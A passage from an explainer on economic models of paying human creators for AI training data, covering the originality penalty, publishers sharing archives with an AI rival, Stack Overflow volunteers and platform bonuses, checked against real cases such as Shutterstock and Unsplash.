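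The shortfall is smaller for creators who follow the same fashions or share the same errors. In a large crowd of them, the value of more effort falls with the square of the effort they have already made. If the company cuts their effort to 79% of the best level, the next unit becomes about 1.6 times as valuable. That matches what the company must pay for it, so it cuts no further. Original creators end up at about 50% of the best level. Dai and colleagues call this gap the originality penalty.

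Original creators' effort falls further below the level that would be best for society than others' effort does, though the company does not necessarily pay original creators a lower price. This shortfall may matter more than its numerical size would imply, because experts and established publishers often have other ways to earn a living and can leave.

The result assumes a single buyer. Several AI companies now pay for content, and a newspaper can sell the same article to each of them, which should narrow the gap. In the model, creators also earn only what the AI company pays, so they would produce nothing if it took their work for free. But Wikipedia's editors and the photographers on Unsplash show that people have other reasons to work.

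### The curse of precision

Dai and colleagues then extend the analysis over time and find that a good AI can damage its own future training data:

1. As the AI improves, ordinary creators rely on it more.
2. Their work becomes more alike, so additional work from them teaches the next version less.
3. The AI company lowers the price it pays for everyone's work.
4. Original creators leave, because they can earn more elsewhere.

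The third step happens because the company pays the same price for every work. If nine out of ten works add nothing and the tenth is worth 1, the company cannot pay more than 0.1 for each without losing money. The creator of the tenth work is then offered at most a tenth of what it is worth.

Buying more ordinary work cannot make up for her departure. Suppose the errors that ordinary creators share limit the AI's accuracy score to 1, however much of their work it learns from. If those errors grow as the AI improves and people rely on it, the limit drops. In the paper's formula, it drops to 0.5 if the variance of the shared error starts at 1 and rises by 2 for each point of accuracy. This differs from the model collapse described earlier because the company is still buying new work from people.

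Dai and colleagues acknowledge two weak points in their argument. First, they assume that the company cannot tell original work from ordinary work when it buys, so it pays one price for both. If it could pay different prices, it could keep the original creators. Second, they assume that the company considers only immediate profit, whereas a company planning for its next few models would have a reason to pay more. The one-price assumption seems to fit a revenue pool that counts every use equally better than it fits a licence negotiated with one newspaper.

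### An intermediary that bargains for everyone

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that negotiates for all the creators together. It pays each creator the full value of her last unit of effort, then uses fixed fees or subsidies to divide the gains. Suppose there are two original creators like the one above, the intermediary costs nothing to run, and the two sides have equal bargaining power:

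| | AI company sets the price | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Price per unit of effort | 0.5 | 1 |
| Effort by each creator | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fixed fee each creator pays | 0 | 0.25 |
| Net payment to each creator | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Each creator's gain after her costs | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| AI company's gain | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The intermediary returns the two fixed fees, 0.5 in total, to the AI company, which would otherwise pay 2 for work worth 2 and have no reason to take part. The fees don't weaken the creators' incentive, because they stay the same however much each creator produces. Creators whose work is more original would also receive a larger share of the creators' gains, according to how much their effort adds to the total.

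To set these payments, the intermediary would have to know how original each creator is, what her effort costs, what she could earn elsewhere and how much effort she made. Nobody has that information, and the attribution methods that might help measure originality often give conflicting results. Dai and colleagues present the design as a benchmark rather than a finished policy. The Internet Licensing Collective also bargains collectively for its members, but it divides the money by use rather than originality.

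These models also leave practical questions open. Creators might not join a bargaining group unless the law required it, and rivals who bargain together would probably need an exemption from competition law. An intermediary could use what readers already pay for similar work as a starting point for prices, but that guide would disappear if AI companies became the main buyers.

### A source that the AI company can replace

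Taitler, Madmon and colleagues (2025) find in *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* that a publisher may even pay an AI company to take its data. In their model, the publisher has a fixed archive, and the AI company can hire experts to recreate any part of it. Users go to the publisher only if the AI lacks what they want.

In their example, serving all the users is worth 1 to either company, and recreating the whole archive costs 0.32. If the publisher refuses to share, the AI company hires the experts, takes every user and makes 0.68, and the publisher makes nothing. If the publisher instead hands over 68% of its archive and pays the AI company 0.068 to accept it, recreating the rest would earn the AI company no more than it cost, so the AI company doesn't do it. The publisher keeps 32% of the users and makes 0.252 after its payment, and the AI company makes 0.748.

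If the AI company instead paid the publisher 0.068 for the same data, it would make 0.612, less than it could make by hiring experts. In the basic model, the two sides can reach an agreement without making either worse off only if the publisher pays the company or provides the data for free. Taitler and colleagues show that payments to the publisher can also benefit both sides when the experts' data overlap less with the archive.

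The archive is fixed, so the model cannot show whether the publisher would write anything new. It does show that experts lose income, since they earn 0.32 for making new data without the deal and nothing with it. A cheap licence for existing work can therefore replace work that an AI company would otherwise have commissioned.

### Volunteers who take on harder questions

The people in these models work for money. *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (Gans, 2024) instead considers volunteers on a site like Stack Overflow and reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Each contributor benefits when a question gets an answer, whoever writes it, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to answer. If AI takes over the easy questions, contributors have less reason to wait, because the remaining questions are less likely to attract another answerer. They therefore take on harder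 questions than before.

To illustrate, suppose an answered question is worth 1 to each contributor, and writing the answer brings 0.2 in satisfaction or reputation. Answering costs 0.5 plus an extra cost that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each round of waiting reduces the value of an answer by 10%. Solving Gans's equation gives:

| AI answers questions with an extra cost up to | People answer questions with an extra cost of | Chance that a contributor answers |
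|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 to 0.14 | 14% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.21 | 11% |
| 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.36 | 6% |
| 0.70 | None | 0% |

AI and people together answer a wider range of questions than people did alone, so Gans concludes that AI is unlikely to run short of training data. But the part that people answer themselves shrinks in every row. This is true for any numbers in his model, because people accept harder questions only when others have become less likely to answer them. He treats the last row as harmless because the AI covers more than people ever did, but that is right only if no new subjects come up.

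Gans also finds that paying contributors achieves less once AI is available. In the second row, raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.3 would bring the chance of an answer back to 14%, but it would raise the hardest question people accept only from 0.21 to 0.24. Each contributor knows that the money will attract others too, which makes waiting more tempting again. For this reason, Gans expects AI companies not to pay for some worthwhile answers.

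He notes two risks that his main result leaves out. A site funded by advertising may close if it loses too many visitors, and the personal reward may shrink if fewer users are there to award reputation points or if volunteers resent giving free data to AI companies. The model also covers only one question at a time, so it leaves out the possibility that contributors abandon the site altogether.

### Paying for human work without detecting AI

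A platform that wants to pay for human work has to avoid paying people to upload AI work instead. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) proposes a flat bonus for any work that earns more than a set amount. In its model, creators can make something by hand at a cost or generate it with AI for free. AI works crowd into the same parts of the market, so each earns less. Work in neglected parts earns more and is more likely to qualify for the bonus, and the platform doesn't need to know whether a person or AI made it.

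In a simulation with a poorly trained AI, nearly everyone used the AI when there was no bonus, and the platform earned 0.781 per consumer. A bonus of 0.15 for works that earned their creators at least 0.110 raised revenue to 0.862, leaving a profit of 0.806 after the bonuses. Lowering the threshold to 0.105 raised revenue further, but the additional bonuses cut profit to 0.789.

The more generous bonus did better over a longer period. Chaimanowong ran ten rounds with a better AI, training each new version on the previous round's works. Consumers had two distinct tastes. Without a bonus, the works drifted into the gap between those tastes, where demand was low, and revenue fell to 0.705 in the last round. With the more generous bonus, which had a threshold of 0.105, last-round revenue was 0.876, and total profit over the ten rounds was 8.19, compared with 7.60 without a bonus.

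But a platform may stop paying for human work long before AI can serve everyone. In a simpler example, half of the consumers want a kind of work that the AI rarely produces. When 15% of the AI's output is of that kind, the platform still gains by paying for human work. At 20%, it earns most by paying nothing and letting everyone use AI, although that half of its audience is still badly served.

In the main simulations, the platform also keeps 90% of revenue before paying bonuses. Chaimanowong puts the usual share for sites such as YouTube at 30% to 45%, which would leave less money for bonuses.

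### Comparing the predictions with what people have done

Luo and colleagues based their equal split on Shutterstock's Contributor Fund. In their example, the weaker creator's income is about seven times what she earned before the site had AI, whereas Shutterstock's contributors reported less than a cent per image in the survey described earlier. A payment that small would rarely cover the cost of staying for someone who no longer sells anything, so she would be more likely to leave than to live on training income. A direct test would track what stock sites charge for human pictures before and after they start paying for training, but no such study appears to exist.

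Large sources seem more reluctant to share, as Keinan and Ben-Porat would expect. Big newspaper publishers block AI crawlers more often than smaller news sites, and Google's payment pilot has attracted more small and mid-sized publishers than large ones. But this could also be because large publishers have lawyers, and some can get a lump sum from OpenAI instead.

In the schemes described earlier, AI companies pay sources, the reverse of the surprising case in Taitler and colleagues' example. Those sources may be harder to replace than the example assumes, or the companies may be paying partly to avoid lawsuits.

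On Unsplash, contributors whose pictures were more unusual made up a smaller share of uploads after the site released its training dataset. That resembles the originality penalty, but the photographers were unpaid, so it cannot show that a dominant buyer underpays them. Chaimanowong cites research by Doshi and Hauser that gives some support to the first steps of the curse of precision. In that research, generative AI made individuals more creative but reduced the variety of their work as a group. Whether that lowers the price of human work and drives original creators away is untested.

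Stack Overflow is the closest match to Gans's model. As he expected, the remaining questions are harder, but the number of advanced questions also fell steeply. When he wrote, the best estimate of ChatGPT's effect was a 16% fall in questions. The experts who could have moved on to harder questions were among those who left. His warnings about lost recognition and a site losing its visitors fit what happened better than his main result does.
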